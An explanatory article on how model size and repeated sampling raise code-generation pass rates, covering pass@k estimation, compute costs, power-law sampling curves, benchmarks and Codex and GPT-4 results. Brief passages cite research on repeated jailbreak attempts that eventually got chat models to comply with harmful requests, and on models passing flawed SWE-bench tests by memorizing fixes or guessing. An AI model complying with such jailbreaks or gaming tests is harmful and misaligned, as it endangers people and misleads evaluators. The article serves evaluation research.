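# Model size and repeated sampling in code generation: how each raises pass rates

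## Model size, samples and pass rates: the basic measures

The pass rate of a code-writing language model, the share of problems it solves, rises when developers make the model larger. It also rises when a user runs the model many times on each problem and keeps a program that works. The two effects are easy to confuse because a headline score may be based on one attempt per problem or on a hundred.

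*Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) compared different sizes of Codex, OpenAI's family of code-writing models, on the same 164 problems. With one attempt per problem, the version with 300 million parameters solved 13.2% and the version with 12 billion solved 28.8%. With a hundred attempts per problem, the small version solved 36.3%. Whether a hundred attempts by the small version are better than one by the large version depends on what each attempt costs to run and on who picks the working program out of the hundred.

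### How a model writes a program and how graders mark it

"Model size" here means the number of parameters, which are the numbers inside a model that training adjusts and that stay fixed afterward. Counts are not perfectly comparable between papers. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) left out the embedding parameters, which turn pieces of text into numbers, because the trends were cleaner without them. Some newer models, called mixture-of-experts models, send each token through only part of the network, so the number of active parameters matters as well as the total.

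A token is a short piece of text, such as a word, part of a word or a run of spaces. At each step the model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities. Software then draws one token at random according to those probabilities and adds it to the text, and the process repeats until the program is complete. A sample is one attempt at a program generated this way, independent of all the others. When a model works as an agent, reading files and running commands over many turns, a sample is one whole run. Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) counted attempts at software repair this way in *Large Language Monkeys*.

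Temperature controls how varied the samples are. At temperature T, a token with score z gets a probability proportional to exp(z/T). If two tokens' scores differ by 1, the higher-scoring one is about 148 times as likely as the other at T = 0.2, but only 3.5 times as likely at T = 0.8. Low temperatures therefore suit a single attempt, while higher ones suit many attempts, where near-copies of the same wrong program would waste samples. For a 679-million-parameter Codex model, Chen and colleagues found that the best temperature was 0.2 for one sample and 0.8 for a hundred. Li, Choi and colleagues (2022), in *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode*, also found that the best temperature rose with the number of samples, though solve rates changed little over a wide range of temperatures. A sampling curve measured at one temperature may still understate the model's pass rate for either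 small or large numbers of samples.

Graders run each program on unit tests, each of which feeds it a particular input and checks the result against the expected one. They do this in a sandbox, an isolated environment with restricted access to files and the network, because generated code may damage the machine. The program counts as correct only if it passes every test, and programming contests add a time limit. Most of the tests are hidden from the model, though a contest problem usually includes one or two examples in its text. Comparing the program's text with a reference solution is simpler but less reliable, because very different programs can do the same job. When Chen and colleagues tried BLEU, a standard measure of textual similarity, the scores of correct and incorrect programs overlapped heavily.

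Tests sometimes give wrong results too. Li and colleagues read one passing program for each of 50 problems that one of their models had apparently solved on HumanEval, the benchmark behind the Codex figures above, and found that about 30% of the programs were wrong. On their own benchmark, CodeContests, for which they had generated many additional tests, the figure was 4%. They also noted that drawing fewer samples tends to lower this error rate. Lenient tests therefore inflate the gains from repeated sampling, because drawing more programs raises the chance that a wrong one passes. Tests can also reject correct programs. Brown and colleagues ran the CodeContests tests on the solutions that the dataset lists as correct, and for 35 of 122 problems some of those solutions failed.

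### Pass@k and its estimator

The standard measure of success over several attempts is pass@k. If one sample solves problem i with probability p_i, then k independent samples all fail with probability (1 − p_i)^k, and at least one passes with probability

1 − (1 − p_i)^k.

Pass@k is the average of this quantity over all problems in the benchmark. Some papers call it coverage.

Chen and colleagues give three HumanEval problems as examples, which the largest Codex model solves with probabilities 0.9, 0.17 and 0.005. Averaged over the three, pass@1 is 36%, pass@10 is 63% and pass@100 is 80%. Nearly all of the rise comes from the two harder problems, and in general the shape of a pass@k curve depends on the spread of the solve probabilities p_i. Averaging the probabilities first and putting 36% into the formula gives 99% for ten samples instead of 63%. This shortcut always gives too high a result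 when problems differ in difficulty, and Roberts, Cho and colleagues (2026) warn against it in *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal*.

In practice nobody knows the p_i. One could draw exactly k samples per problem and note whether any passes, but the result would vary a good deal from run to run. Chen and colleagues instead drew a larger number n (200 in their case), counted the c samples that passed, and estimated pass@k for each problem as

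1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. The fraction is the share of all possible groups of k samples that contain no correct program. Suppose that 2 of 10 samples pass and k is 5. There are C(10, 5) = 252 groups of five, and C(8, 5) = 56 of them consist of failures only. The estimate is 1 − 56/252, or 0.78. If fewer than k samples failed, every group contains a success and the estimate is 1.

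The estimator is unbiased, meaning that it is right on average whatever n is. Any group of k samples fails completely with probability (1 − p)^k, so the fraction of all such groups that fail has the same expected value. Using the observed success rate, here 0.2, to compute 1 − (1 − 0.2)^5 = 0.67 underestimates pass@k on average, because it amounts to drawing the five samples with replacement, so that the same failure can turn up twice. Chen and colleagues found that some of the underestimate remained even when n was more than five times k. Its size depends on n, so two laboratories using this shortcut with different n would report different scores for the same model.

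Under pass@k, a problem counts as solved if any of the k samples is correct. This assumes oracle selection, in which the user always finds a correct program by using the hidden tests. A programmer who lacks those tests will usually do worse. Li and colleagues therefore used a second measure, n@k, in which the system draws k samples but may submit only n of them for marking. (This n is the number of submissions, not the n in the estimator.) They mostly reported 10@k. Pass@k is the special case in which the system submits all k samples, so it is an upper bound on the pass rate that k samples can achieve.

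### What a sample costs

Comparing large and small models requires a common measure of compute, usually the number of arithmetic operations. Kaplan and colleagues derived this count from the structure of the transformer, the network design behind nearly all language models. For each token, every parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition, so a model with N parameters needs about 2N operations per token. For a mixture-of-experts model, N is the number of active parameters. Generating k samples of T tokens each therefore takes about 2NkT operations in total.

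Roberts and colleagues rearrange the rule to give the number of samples a fixed compute budget allows, k = C/(2N), where C is the budget in operations per token position and N is the number of parameters. A budget of 140 billion operations allows one sample from a 70-billion-parameter model, ten from a 7-billion-parameter model and seventy from a 1-billion-parameter model. If answers are of equal length, a hundred samples from the 300-million-parameter version of Codex take two and a half times as much compute as one sample from the 12-billion-parameter version, so the small model's 36.3% was the higher result but also took more compute.

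The rule is approximate. It counts only generated tokens, but the model also has to read the prompt, and repeated samples can share that work, as the derivation in *AgentTTS* (2025) makes explicit. With a 1,000-token prompt and a hundred 500-token answers, the model processes 51,000 tokens if it reads the prompt once and 150,000 if it rereads it for each answer. The rule also omits attention, the mechanism that relates each new token to the earlier ones, which takes more computation as the text gets longer. In the formula of Kaplan and colleagues, for a network of standard shape, attention takes as much computation as everything else once the number of tokens in the text reaches twelve times the network's width. For a width of 4,096, that is about 49,000 tokens, far longer than any short function but possible in a long agent run. An operation count also does not translate directly into money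 or time. Brown and colleagues call it a crude measure, partly because many samples from the same prompt can run together in large batches, which use the hardware more efficiently than single requests do.

The product 2NkT also separates three ways of spending more when a model is in use. Doubling the model size, the number of samples or the length of each answer doubles the bill in each case, at least to a first approximation, but the three do different things to the p_i:

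- A larger model has new, usually higher, probabilities of success. Somebody has to train it first, at about 6N operations per training token, since the learning step adds roughly twice the work of the forward calculation.
- More samples leave every p_i where it was and give the model more draws at the same odds.
- Longer reasoning, in which the model writes out intermediate steps before the program, can change the p_i without changing a single parameter.

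Researchers can compare repeated sampling with longer reasoning at equal compute. *Linguistic Generalizability of Test-Time Scaling in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) describes an experiment in mathematics that matched the number of operations used for one long line of reasoning to the number used to draw 2, 4 or 8 answers and score them with a second model. Many published coding scores combine the effects of model size, repeated sampling and reasoning length, so a score reported without its k and reasoning length is hard to attribute to model size.

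### Three scales for one gain

The size of an improvement in pass rate depends on the scale used to measure it. Percentage points count the extra problems solved out of a hundred. A ratio divides the new pass rate by the old one. The log-odds of a pass rate p are ln(p/(1 − p)), and a gain in log-odds is the new value minus the old.

| Rise in pass rate | Percentage points | Ratio | Gain in log-odds |
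|---|---|---|---|
| 2% to 4% | 2 | 2.00 | 0.71 |
| 40% to 57% | 17 | 1.43 | 0.69 |

A rise in pass rate from 40% to about 57% is more than eight times as large in percentage points as a rise from 2% to 4%, but the rise from 2% to 4% is larger as a ratio. The two are practically equal in log-odds, because the odds of success roughly double in both cases, from 2:3 to about 4:3 and from 1:49 to 1:24. The choice of scale can therefore make the same result look large or small. For example, Brown and colleagues report that 10,000 samples raised the pass rate of the small model Gemma-2B on CodeContests by a factor of more than 300, from 0.02% to 7.1%, which is a rise of about seven percentage points.

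Log-odds are the fairest scale for comparing gains that start from different levels, because gains in percentage points shrink near 0% and 100%, and ratios are capped at high pass rates (60% cannot double). The scale has some empirical support, since Chen and colleagues observed that pass rates follow a sigmoid (S-shaped) curve when plotted against the logarithm of model size, and the standard sigmoid is a straight line in log-odds. But log-odds magnify noise near 0% and 100%, and are undefined at those exact values. On a benchmark of 164 problems, a rise from 2% to 4% means about three more problems solved, which could easily be luck. Percentage points remain the natural scale for a user who wants to know how many more tasks will get done.

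### The benchmarks

Five collections of problems supply most of the evidence on size and sampling:

- HumanEval, which Chen and colleagues released with Codex, has 164 hand-written Python functions to complete from a short description, with 7.7 tests each on average.
- CodeContests, from Li and colleagues, has a test set of 165 problems from the contest site Codeforces, all published after the material that AlphaCode trained on, with about 200 tests each.
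- LiveCodeBench, which Jain, Han and colleagues (2024), in *LiveCodeBench*, introduced, collects dated problems from three contest sites so that graders can test a model only on those newer than its training data.
- SWE-bench, from Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *SWE-bench*, has 2,294 real bug reports and feature requests from 12 Python projects, each of which the model must resolve by editing the project's code; SWE-bench Lite is a subset of 300 and SWE-bench Verified a subset of 500 that engineers checked by hand.
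- AutoCodeBench, from Chou, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *AutoCodeBench*, has 3,920 problems in 20 programming languages, which a language model wrote and for which running code supplied the expected outputs.

Some of these benchmarks have become less useful with age. Chou and colleagues already regarded HumanEval as outdated in 2025. On SWE-bench, the best model in the original experiments resolved 1.96% of the issues, while the top score on the Verified subset had reached 80.9% by February 2026. That month, OpenAI announced in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) that it had stopped reporting Verified scores. It had examined 138 of the 500 problems, chosen because a strong model often failed them, and found serious flaws in 59.4% of those, or about a sixth of the whole set. One problem's tests require a function with a particular name that appears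 nowhere in the task description. A model can pass such a test by remembering the real fix from its training data, and OpenAI found signs of such memorization in every leading model it tested. A model can also pass by guessing, and drawing a hundred samples gives it a hundred chances to do so. OpenAI recommended replacing the benchmark with a newer one, SWE-Bench Pro, but by July it estimated in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* (2026) that about 30% of the tasks there were also broken.

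## What probability theory predicts for repeated sampling

If a model solves a problem with probability p per sample, the chance that all k samples fail is (1 − p)^k, which shrinks by the same factor with each extra sample. At p = 0.1, ten samples all fail 35% of the time, and a hundred all fail about 3 times in 100,000. For small p, (1 − p)^k is close to e^(−kp), so the number of samples needed is on the order of 1/p. The model will probably not solve the problem with far fewer samples than that, and it almost certainly will with several times as many.

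Benchmark averages improve much more slowly. Brown and colleagues found that their curves roughly follow

−ln(pass@k) ≈ a·k^(−b),

with positive constants a and b that depend on the model and the benchmark. This is a power law, a relation in which one quantity varies as a fixed power of another. When pass@k is close to 1, the left side is almost the same as the failure rate 1 − pass@k (0.051 against 0.05 at a pass rate of 95%). With b = 0.3, halving the remaining failures takes ten times as many samples, and halving them again takes ten times as many once more. If failure falls exponentially on every single problem, it is odd that the average over problems falls so slowly.

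In *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) posed and solved this puzzle. They reused two datasets, neither about code. In the first, open Pythia models with 70 million to 12 billion parameters attempted 128 competition problems from the MATH dataset. The second recorded repeated jailbreaks, which are attempts to make a model comply with harmful requests, on well-known chat models and 159 such requests. In both datasets, the failure rate on each problem fell exponentially, as expected, but the failure rate averaged over problems followed a power law for every model but one.

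### From exponentials to a power law

The explanation lies in how the solve probabilities are spread over the benchmark. Let f(p) be their density, which is high where many problems have a solve probability near p. The average failure rate after k samples is the integral of (1 − p)^k f(p) over all p from 0 to 1. The argument then runs as follows:

1. For large k, replace (1 − p)^k by e^(−kp). Problems with p well above 1/k now contribute almost nothing, because the model has already solved them. After 1,000 samples, nearly all the remaining failures come from problems with p of a few thousandths or less.
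2. Suppose that near zero the density behaves like C·p^(b−1), for some positive C and b. If b = 1, the density is flat there. If b is below 1, problems pile up near zero, and if b is above 1, they thin out.
3. The share of problems with p below 1/k is then (C/b)·k^(−b). Taking ten times as many samples cuts this share by a factor of 10^b, however fast each single problem falls.
4. For the exact constant, substitute u = kp in the integral of C·p^(b−1)·e^(−kp). The factor k^(−b) comes out in front, and what remains is the gamma function Γ(b), a fixed number for any given b. The average failure rate is therefore close to C·Γ(b)·k^(−b).
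5. Since −ln(1 − x) is nearly x for small x, −ln(pass@k) falls with the same power.

Schaeffer and colleagues also proved the converse. If −ln(pass@k) falls as k^(−b), then under mild conditions the density near zero must behave like p^(b−1). The exponent of the sampling curve therefore depends only on the benchmark problems that are hardest for that model.

Other densities of p produce different curves. If every problem has the same p, or if no p lies below some minimum, the average failure rate also falls exponentially. *Don't Let Gains FADE* (2026) adds a case in between, in which the density extends down to p = 0 but shrinks extremely fast near it, like exp(−c/p^α) for positive constants c and α. The failure rate then falls faster than any power of k. Llama 3 8B Instruct, the exceptional model in the jailbreak data, fits this pattern. Every harmful request worked on it within the sampling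 budget, so it had no tail of nearly impossible requests and its curve fell faster than a power law.

A density is also an idealization, because a real benchmark has a finite number of problems. For any given model, one of them is the hardest it can solve. Once k is far beyond 1/p for that problem, the curve must fall exponentially, or level off if the model has no chance of solving some of the others. A power law can therefore describe only a middle range of k.

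It is less clear why solve probabilities should have a power-law tail. Schaeffer and colleagues conjecture that benchmark designers deliberately choose problems of widely varying difficulty, and that researchers are more likely to take an interest in a curve that follows a neat power law.

A further weakness of the mathematics data is that those power laws partly describe lucky guessing of short numerical answers. In *Keep Guessing?*, Yona, Honovich and colleagues (2025) compared repeated sampling on the same 128 MATH problems with a method that ignores the question and lists the most common answers in the training set. Every Pythia model did worse than the list. The researchers also read ten correct answers from the largest Pythia model and found wrong reasoning in nine. Programming problems have no comparable list of common answers, so the exponents from MATH are a poor guide to code, although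 the derivation applies to any benchmark.

Levi (2024), in *A Simple Model of Inference Scaling Laws*, fitted curves from Brown and colleagues for both coding and mathematics, using a Beta distribution of solve probabilities and an overall ceiling on the pass rate. The Beta distribution is a flexible family of curves on the interval from 0 to 1. The density of Beta(b, β) is proportional to p^(b−1)(1 − p)^(β−1), so its first parameter is the exponent b from the derivation, and its mean is b/(b + β). Levi's fits gave b of about 0.35, which implies a heavy concentration of problems with solve probabilities near 0. He showed that a different formula fits about as well. It treats all problems as equally hard but successive attempts as correlated, so that k attempts count as fewer than k independent ones. Varying difficulty is the more natural explanation, because the samples are independent once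 the problem is fixed, but a good fit to the average curve does not establish the distribution of solve probabilities.

### Three benchmarks with the same pass@1

Three hypothetical benchmarks show how much the pass rate under repeated sampling depends on the spread of p, the probability that a single sample solves a given problem. The model scores 10% on each with a single sample. In the first, every problem has p = 0.1. In the second, p follows a Beta(1, 9) distribution, which has a mean of 0.1. In the third, a fifth of the problems have p = 0.5 and the rest have p = 0.

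The second case has a simple formula. The density of Beta(1, β) is β(1 − p)^(β−1), and multiplying by (1 − p)^k and integrating gives an average failure rate of β/(β + k). Therefore

pass@k = k/(β + k),

which is k/(9 + k) here.

| Solve probabilities | pass@1 | pass@10 | pass@100 | pass@1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| p = 0.1 for every problem | 10% | 65% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| p follows Beta(1, 9) | 10% | 53% | 92% | 99% |
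| p = 0.5 for a fifth, 0 for the rest | 10% | 20% | 20% | 20% |

A published pass@1 of 10% is compatible with all three rows. In the third row, drawing a thousand samples per problem solves no more problems than drawing ten.

In the second row, Beta(1, 9), the first sample has a 10% chance of solving a randomly chosen problem. If m samples have failed, the chance that the next one succeeds is 1/(10 + m), which is 5% after ten failures and 1% after ninety. The chance falls because each failure is evidence that the problem is hard, even though the model has not become any worse.

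Meir, Keidar and colleagues (2026) showed in *More Bang for the Buck* that the order of attempts affects how many problems a fixed budget solves. The average number of attempts needed to solve a random problem equals the sum of the failure rates after 0, 1, 2, … samples. When failure falls as k^(−b) with b at or below 1, that sum is infinite. They regard exponents below 1 as the common case for language models. In that case, repeating each problem until it is solved eventually uses most of the budget on a few very hard problems, and the number solved grows only as the budget to the power b. Meir and colleagues proved that it is best to try each unsolved problem once per round, moving on after a failure. On a very large pool of problems, the number solved then grows in proportion to the budget. They confirmed the advantage in experiments that included HumanEval and SWE-bench Lite. Pass@k doesn't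 measure this advantage because it gives every problem the same k samples, even if an early one passes.

### What a larger model might change

A larger model has different solve probabilities, so in theory its sampling curve can differ from the small model's in more than one way.

The simplest possibility is a sideways shift. Under Beta(1, β), the odds of success within k samples are k/β, so the log-odds of pass@k are

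ln k − ln β.

Plotted against the logarithm of k, this is a straight line with slope 1. A better model has a smaller β, which shifts the line to the left. Suppose a small model has β = 99 and a pass@1 of 1%, and a large one has β = 9 and a pass@1 of 10%. The ratio of the two βs is 11, so the small model needs 11 times as many samples as the large one to reach any given pass rate. The small model reaches 10% with 11 samples and 53% with 110. For other values of b, the curve depends almost entirely on k/β when β is large, so changing β still shifts it sideways.

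If this hypothesis is right, model size and number of samples are interchangeable at a fixed rate. The large model would then be cheaper exactly when one of its samples costs less than eleven from the small model, whatever the target pass rate.

The gap in percentage points does not show whether such a shift has occurred. Between these two models, it is 9 points at one sample, 54 at thirty and 8 at a thousand, while the gap in log-odds is 2.4 throughout. A researcher could conclude that the large model benefits more from sampling by looking only at the range from one to thirty samples, or that the small model does by looking only at the range from thirty to a thousand.

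The other main possibility is a steeper slope. A larger model may disproportionately raise the probabilities of problems that were almost impossible for the small one. The density near zero is then thinner, the exponent b is higher, and the large model's failure rate falls faster with k. Suppose the large model's probabilities follow Beta(2, 18) instead of Beta(1, 9). Its pass@1 is still 10%, but its failure rate after k samples is now (18 × 19)/((18 + k)(19 + k)), which eventually falls as 1/k². The table gives the number of samples that the small model, still Beta(1, 99), needs to match it.

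| Samples from the large model | Small-model samples to match, sideways shift | Small-model samples to match, steeper slope |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11 | 11 |
| 10 | 110 | 136 |
| 100 | 1,100 | about 4,000 |
| 1,000 | 11,000 | about 300,000 |

The two hypotheses make the same prediction at one sample and are hard to tell apart at ten. At a thousand, one sample from the large model is worth 11 from the small one under one hypothesis and 300 under the other. In the second case, size and sampling would reinforce each other, and the number of small-model samples needed to match one large-model sample would not be fixed. The reverse is also possible. A model that improved on problems of middling difficulty but not on the hardest would have a higher pass@1 and a flatter curve, and a weaker model could overtake it at large k.

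*Learning Shrinks the Hard Tail* (Levi, 2026) offers a possible explanation for the steeper slope, using a linear prediction model simple enough to solve on paper. Each problem has its own amount of unavoidable noise, and an attempt succeeds if it lands within a fixed distance of the target. The failure rate falls as a power of k, the number of attempts, and the exponent is the smaller of two numbers. One depends only on how many intrinsically hard problems the task contains. The other is inversely related to the predictor's average error. While that error is large, many moderately difficult problems behave like very hard ones. More training removes this effect and steepens the curve until the exponent reaches the limit set by the task. Levi therefore recommends using compute for training until the slope stops rising, and for more attempts after that.

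Levi found the predicted pattern in simulations, in an image-labeling task, and in a small language model that he trained on between 10 and 6,309 worked answers to school math problems. These experiments all varied the amount of training data and kept model size fixed. The idea that the exponent also grows as language models are scaled up is a conjecture, and Levi notes that a stronger model might change the limit itself.

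Measured exponents seem to support the steeper slope. In the fits of Schaeffer and colleagues, b rises from 0.194 for the smallest Pythia model to 0.370 for the largest. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues, 2025) reports steeper curves on HumanEval for models with more training compute. *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* (2025) finds that pass@k on school mathematics improves faster with training compute when k is larger.

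But all three use −ln(pass@k), and on that scale a pure sideways shift also looks like a steeper slope. For Beta(1, β), −ln(pass@k) equals ln(1 + β/k). On log-log axes, the magnitude of its slope at k = 1 is 0.21 for β = 99 and 0.39 for β = 9, although both models have the same tail exponent of 1. The weaker model is at an earlier point on the same bending curve. A rise in the fitted exponent from about 0.2 to about 0.4 therefore doesn't prove that the tail is thinner. A safer test is to slide one whole curve along the log-k axis and see whether it matches the other. Brown and colleagues did this and found that curves within a model family have similar shapes.

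The theorem takes b as an input, so it doesn't help choose between the hypotheses. The answer for code depends on how the solve probabilities of nearly impossible problems change as a model grows, and only measurements on real code models can show that.

### Forecasting pass@k from few samples

Those measurements take a lot of compute, because the standard estimator of pass@k needs at least k samples per problem. Estimating pass@1,000 from fifty samples per problem therefore requires extrapolation. Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025) examined how well such extrapolation works in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*.

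The most common method is to estimate pass@k for every k up to the number of samples drawn, plot the results on log-log axes and extend a straight line through them. Kazdan and colleagues list several faults in this method. The points are not independent, because all the estimates for a given problem come from a single count of successes, so a hundred points provide much less evidence than their number suggests. The points also differ in variance, which ordinary regression ignores. Finally, Kazdan and colleagues fitted the line to the logarithm of the pass rate itself, which sets no upper limit on the predictions, and the line often predicted pass rates above 100%.

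The most serious fault is that a power law holds only for large k, while the data come from small k. Suppose the true failure rate is 0.85/k + 0.1/k^0.2. The first term is larger initially, but the second shrinks more slowly and eventually dominates. Pass@1 is 5% and pass@10 is 85%. Extending a straight line through the two failure rates on log-log axes gives an estimate that 0.4% of problems will remain unsolved after 1,000 samples. The true figure is 2.6%, about seven times as high. The estimate is too low because the line's slope mostly reflects the first term, even though the second already accounts for about 43% of failures at ten samples.

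Another method is to estimate the distribution of solve probabilities and compute pass@k from it. Schaeffer and colleagues did this by sorting the observed success rates into bins and fitting a Beta-like curve to the bin counts. On synthetic data with a known exponent, their relative error was about a tenth of the straight-line fit's. But Kazdan and colleagues found that the binning puts too much weight on very hard problems, so the method consistently underestimates pass@k at large k.

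Their own method does not use bins. It assumes that the solve probabilities follow a Beta distribution and that the number of successes on each problem is binomial, then chooses the two Beta parameters that make the observed counts most likely. It treats zero successes in ten samples as only weak evidence that a problem is hard, since a problem with p = 0.05 produces that result 60% of the time.

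They also changed how they divide samples among problems. The hardest problems determine the curve at large k, where it hardly matters whether an easy problem has p = 0.25 or 0.75. Each new sample therefore goes to the problem with the fewest successes so far, or to the one with the fewest attempts if there is a tie. The straight-line method cannot use these data because it needs the same number of samples for every problem.

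Kazdan and colleagues tested the methods on CodeContests, MATH and a set of jailbreak prompts, using 10,000 recorded samples per problem as the ground truth. From small subsets of these samples, they predicted pass@k for k between 10 and 1,000. Their method was the most accurate across models and datasets, and for some models its mean squared error was less than a tenth of its rivals'. Its advantage was largest on synthetic data. With 64 problems, solve probabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1, and only 256 samples in total, the binned method's estimate of pass@1,000 was off by about 17 percentage points, while the new fit was off by less than half a point even without adaptive sampling. This test favored the new fit because an even spread is itself a Beta distribution, Beta(1, 1).

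Pass rates on real benchmark problems may not follow a Beta distribution. The method then settles on the best-fitting Beta distribution as the number of samples grows, and the forecast may stay wrong. An obvious source of error is problems that the model cannot solve at all. In one of the paper's examples, half of the problems have p = 0.3 and the other half have p = 0, so pass@k can never exceed 50%. When samples were spread evenly, impossible problems could not be distinguished from hard ones, and the predicted pass rate was too high. Adaptive sampling corrected this much sooner because it used nearly all its samples on the problems with p = 0. Levi's simple model includes an explicit parameter for the maximum pass rate, but that maximum is hard to estimate from the early part of a curve that is still rising.

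The observed success counts limit every forecasting method. A problem with p = 0.001 has a 90% chance of yielding no success in a hundred samples, but ten thousand samples would almost certainly solve it. If 30% of a benchmark's problems show no success after a hundred samples each, pass@10,000 could be anywhere from 70% to nearly 100%, and any narrower forecast depends on an assumption about the shape of the distribution. Kazdan and colleagues point out that even the 10,000 samples per problem used as the ground truth cannot measure probabilities much below 0.0001.

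The round-by-round procedure of Meir and colleagues can measure the exponent directly with less compute. After k rounds, every unsolved problem has had k attempts, so the share still unsolved estimates the failure rate at k. Problems drop out once the model solves them, so the later rounds, which provide the information about the tail, take less compute than the first.

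## Experiments on model families trained with one recipe

To see how a sampling curve changes with model size, researchers need models that differ in little besides size. Models from different laboratories also differ in their training data, which can outweigh the effect of size. Chen and colleagues tested GPT-Neo, an open model with 2.7 billion parameters whose training text was about 8% code, alongside Codex, which they had trained on Python files from GitHub. GPT-Neo solved 6.4% of the HumanEval problems with one sample and 21.4% with a hundred. The Codex model with 85 million parameters, about a thirtieth of the size, solved slightly more (8.2% and 22.4%).

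Researchers avoid this problem by training a family of models with the same architecture, data sources and rules for choosing settings such as the learning rate. Size is still not the only difference, because larger models usually get more training compute. If every model trains on the same number of tokens, a model with ten times the parameters uses ten times the compute. Many developers also increase the training data in proportion to size, which uses compute more efficiently. Ten times the parameters then means a hundred times the compute. A rise in pass rate across such a family comes from parameters and data together, and separating their effects requires a family that varies the two independently.

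### Codex: size and samples in one table

Codex is a fixed-data family. Chen and colleagues trained GPT models of eight sizes on 100 billion tokens of code each, more than 8,000 tokens per parameter for the smallest model and about 8 for the largest. The results are from 2021 and much stronger models have replaced these, but few published tables on code generation vary both model size and number of samples. The last three columns of the table below give the gain from one sample to a hundred on the three scales introduced earlier.

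| Parameters | pass@1 | pass@10 | pass@100 | Gain in points | Ratio | Gain in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 million | 2.0% | 3.6% | 8.6% | 6.6 | 4.3 | 1.53 |
| 25 million | 3.2% | 7.1% | 12.9% | 9.7 | 4.0 | 1.50 |
| 42 million | 5.1% | 8.8% | 15.6% | 10.5 | 3.1 | 1.24 |
| 85 million | 8.2% | 12.8% | 22.4% | 14.2 | 2.7 | 1.17 |
| 300 million | 13.2% | 20.4% | 36.3% | 23.1 | 2.8 | 1.32 |
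| 679 million | 16.2% | 25.7% | 41.0% | 24.7 | 2.5 | 1.28 |
| 2.5 billion | 21.4% | 35.4% | 59.5% | 38.1 | 2.8 | 1.69 |
| 12 billion | 28.8% | 46.8% | 72.3% | 43.5 | 2.5 | 1.86 |

Chen and colleagues used a temperature of 0.2 for pass@1 and 0.8 for pass@100. The first and last columns therefore compare a good setting for one sample with a good setting for a hundred, which is the comparison a user would care about. They are not two points on a single sampling curve, because changing the temperature changes the solve probabilities.

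The gain from sampling grows steadily with model size when measured in percentage points, from 6.6 to 43.5, but shrinks as a ratio, from 4.3 to 2.5. In log-odds, it falls from 1.53 to 1.17 over the four smallest models and then climbs unevenly to 1.86. The two largest models have the largest log-odds gains, which might mean that bigger models make better use of extra samples, but the figures for the small models are too noisy to establish a trend. The smallest model's pass@1 of 2.0% amounts to about three problems out of 164, and one more solved problem would have cut its log-odds gain from 1.53 to 1.25.

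The table also shows how much larger a model must be for one sample from it to do about as well as a hundred samples from a smaller model.

| Smaller model, 100 samples | Larger model, 1 sample | Size ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 12 million: 8.6% | 85 million: 8.2% | 7 |
| 42 million: 15.6% | 679 million: 16.2% | 16 |
| 85 million: 22.4% | 2.5 billion: 21.4% | 29 |
| 300 million: 36.3% | 12 billion: 28.8% | over 40 |

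Drawing 100 samples raises the pass rate as much as making the model seven times larger at the small end of the family, and more than forty times larger at the large end. These figures assume an oracle that picks a correct sample whenever there is one, and they ignore the compute used to generate the samples. The equivalent increase in size is greater for larger models mainly because extra parameters help a single sample less as models grow. The log-odds of pass@1 rise by about 1.7 per tenfold increase in size between 12 million and 85 million parameters, but by only 0.6 between 679 million and 12 billion. For pass@100, the rise shrinks much less, from 1.3 to 1.1.

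The slowdown may reflect the mix of problems in HumanEval, where a small model can quickly learn to write the easiest functions. Another possible reason is that all the models trained on the same amount of code, which left the large ones with far fewer tokens per parameter, but the loss figures do not support this. Loss, which measures how badly a model predicts held-out text (here Python code), fell by about 26% with every tenfold increase in size, following a power law with exponent 0.13. If the large models were short of data, their loss should have fallen more slowly.

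The table also allows a test of the sideways shift from the previous section, under which the smaller model needs the same multiple of samples at every k. The Codex models with 300 million and 2.5 billion parameters fit this well, with a multiple of about ten at both points we can compare. The smaller model solves 20.4% with ten samples, against 21.4% for the larger with one, and 36.3% with a hundred, against 35.4% for the larger with ten. For the models with 85 million and 300 million parameters, the multiple starts at about ten and then falls somewhat. The smaller model solves 12.8% with ten samples, against 13.2% for the larger with one, and 22.4% with a hundred, against 20.4% for the larger with ten. A sideways shift therefore describes Codex reasonably well up to a hundred samples. The table has no data at much larger k, where a steeper slope would be easiest to detect.

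### Forecasting GPT-4 from smaller models

If pass rates change smoothly along a ladder, it should be possible to predict the top rung from the lower ones. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes such a forecast for HumanEval. If p_i(C) is the probability that a model trained with compute C solves problem i with one sample, the report's law is

average of −ln p_i(C) = a·C^(−r),

where a and r are positive constants and the average runs over a chosen set of problems. OpenAI fitted the law to models trained with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute and recorded its predictions before GPT-4's training was complete.

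A problem with solve probability p takes 1/p samples on average, so −ln p, on the left side of the law, is the logarithm of that number. Under the law, the logarithm of the typical number of samples needed shrinks as a power of training compute. Suppose that multiplying compute by some factor reduces the typical number from 100 to 10, which halves its logarithm. Multiplying compute by the same factor again halves the logarithm again and reduces the number to about 3.

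Averaging logarithms gives hard problems a lot of weight and is undefined if any p_i is zero. OpenAI therefore restricted the law to problems that every model in the fit solved at least once in a large number of samples. It set aside the 15 hardest HumanEval problems and sorted the rest into six groups by how well smaller models had done on them. The prediction was very accurate for the third-easiest group, the only one OpenAI plotted, and almost as accurate for the others, except that GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest group. OpenAI noted that performance on individual problems sometimes gets worse as models scale up.

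The forecast is good evidence that pass rates on code follow training compute regularly over a thousandfold range. It is weaker evidence about model size, because OpenAI did not disclose the models' parameter counts or how much data they were trained on. It also covers only problems that small models could occasionally solve, which excludes the problems that determine a sampling curve at large k.

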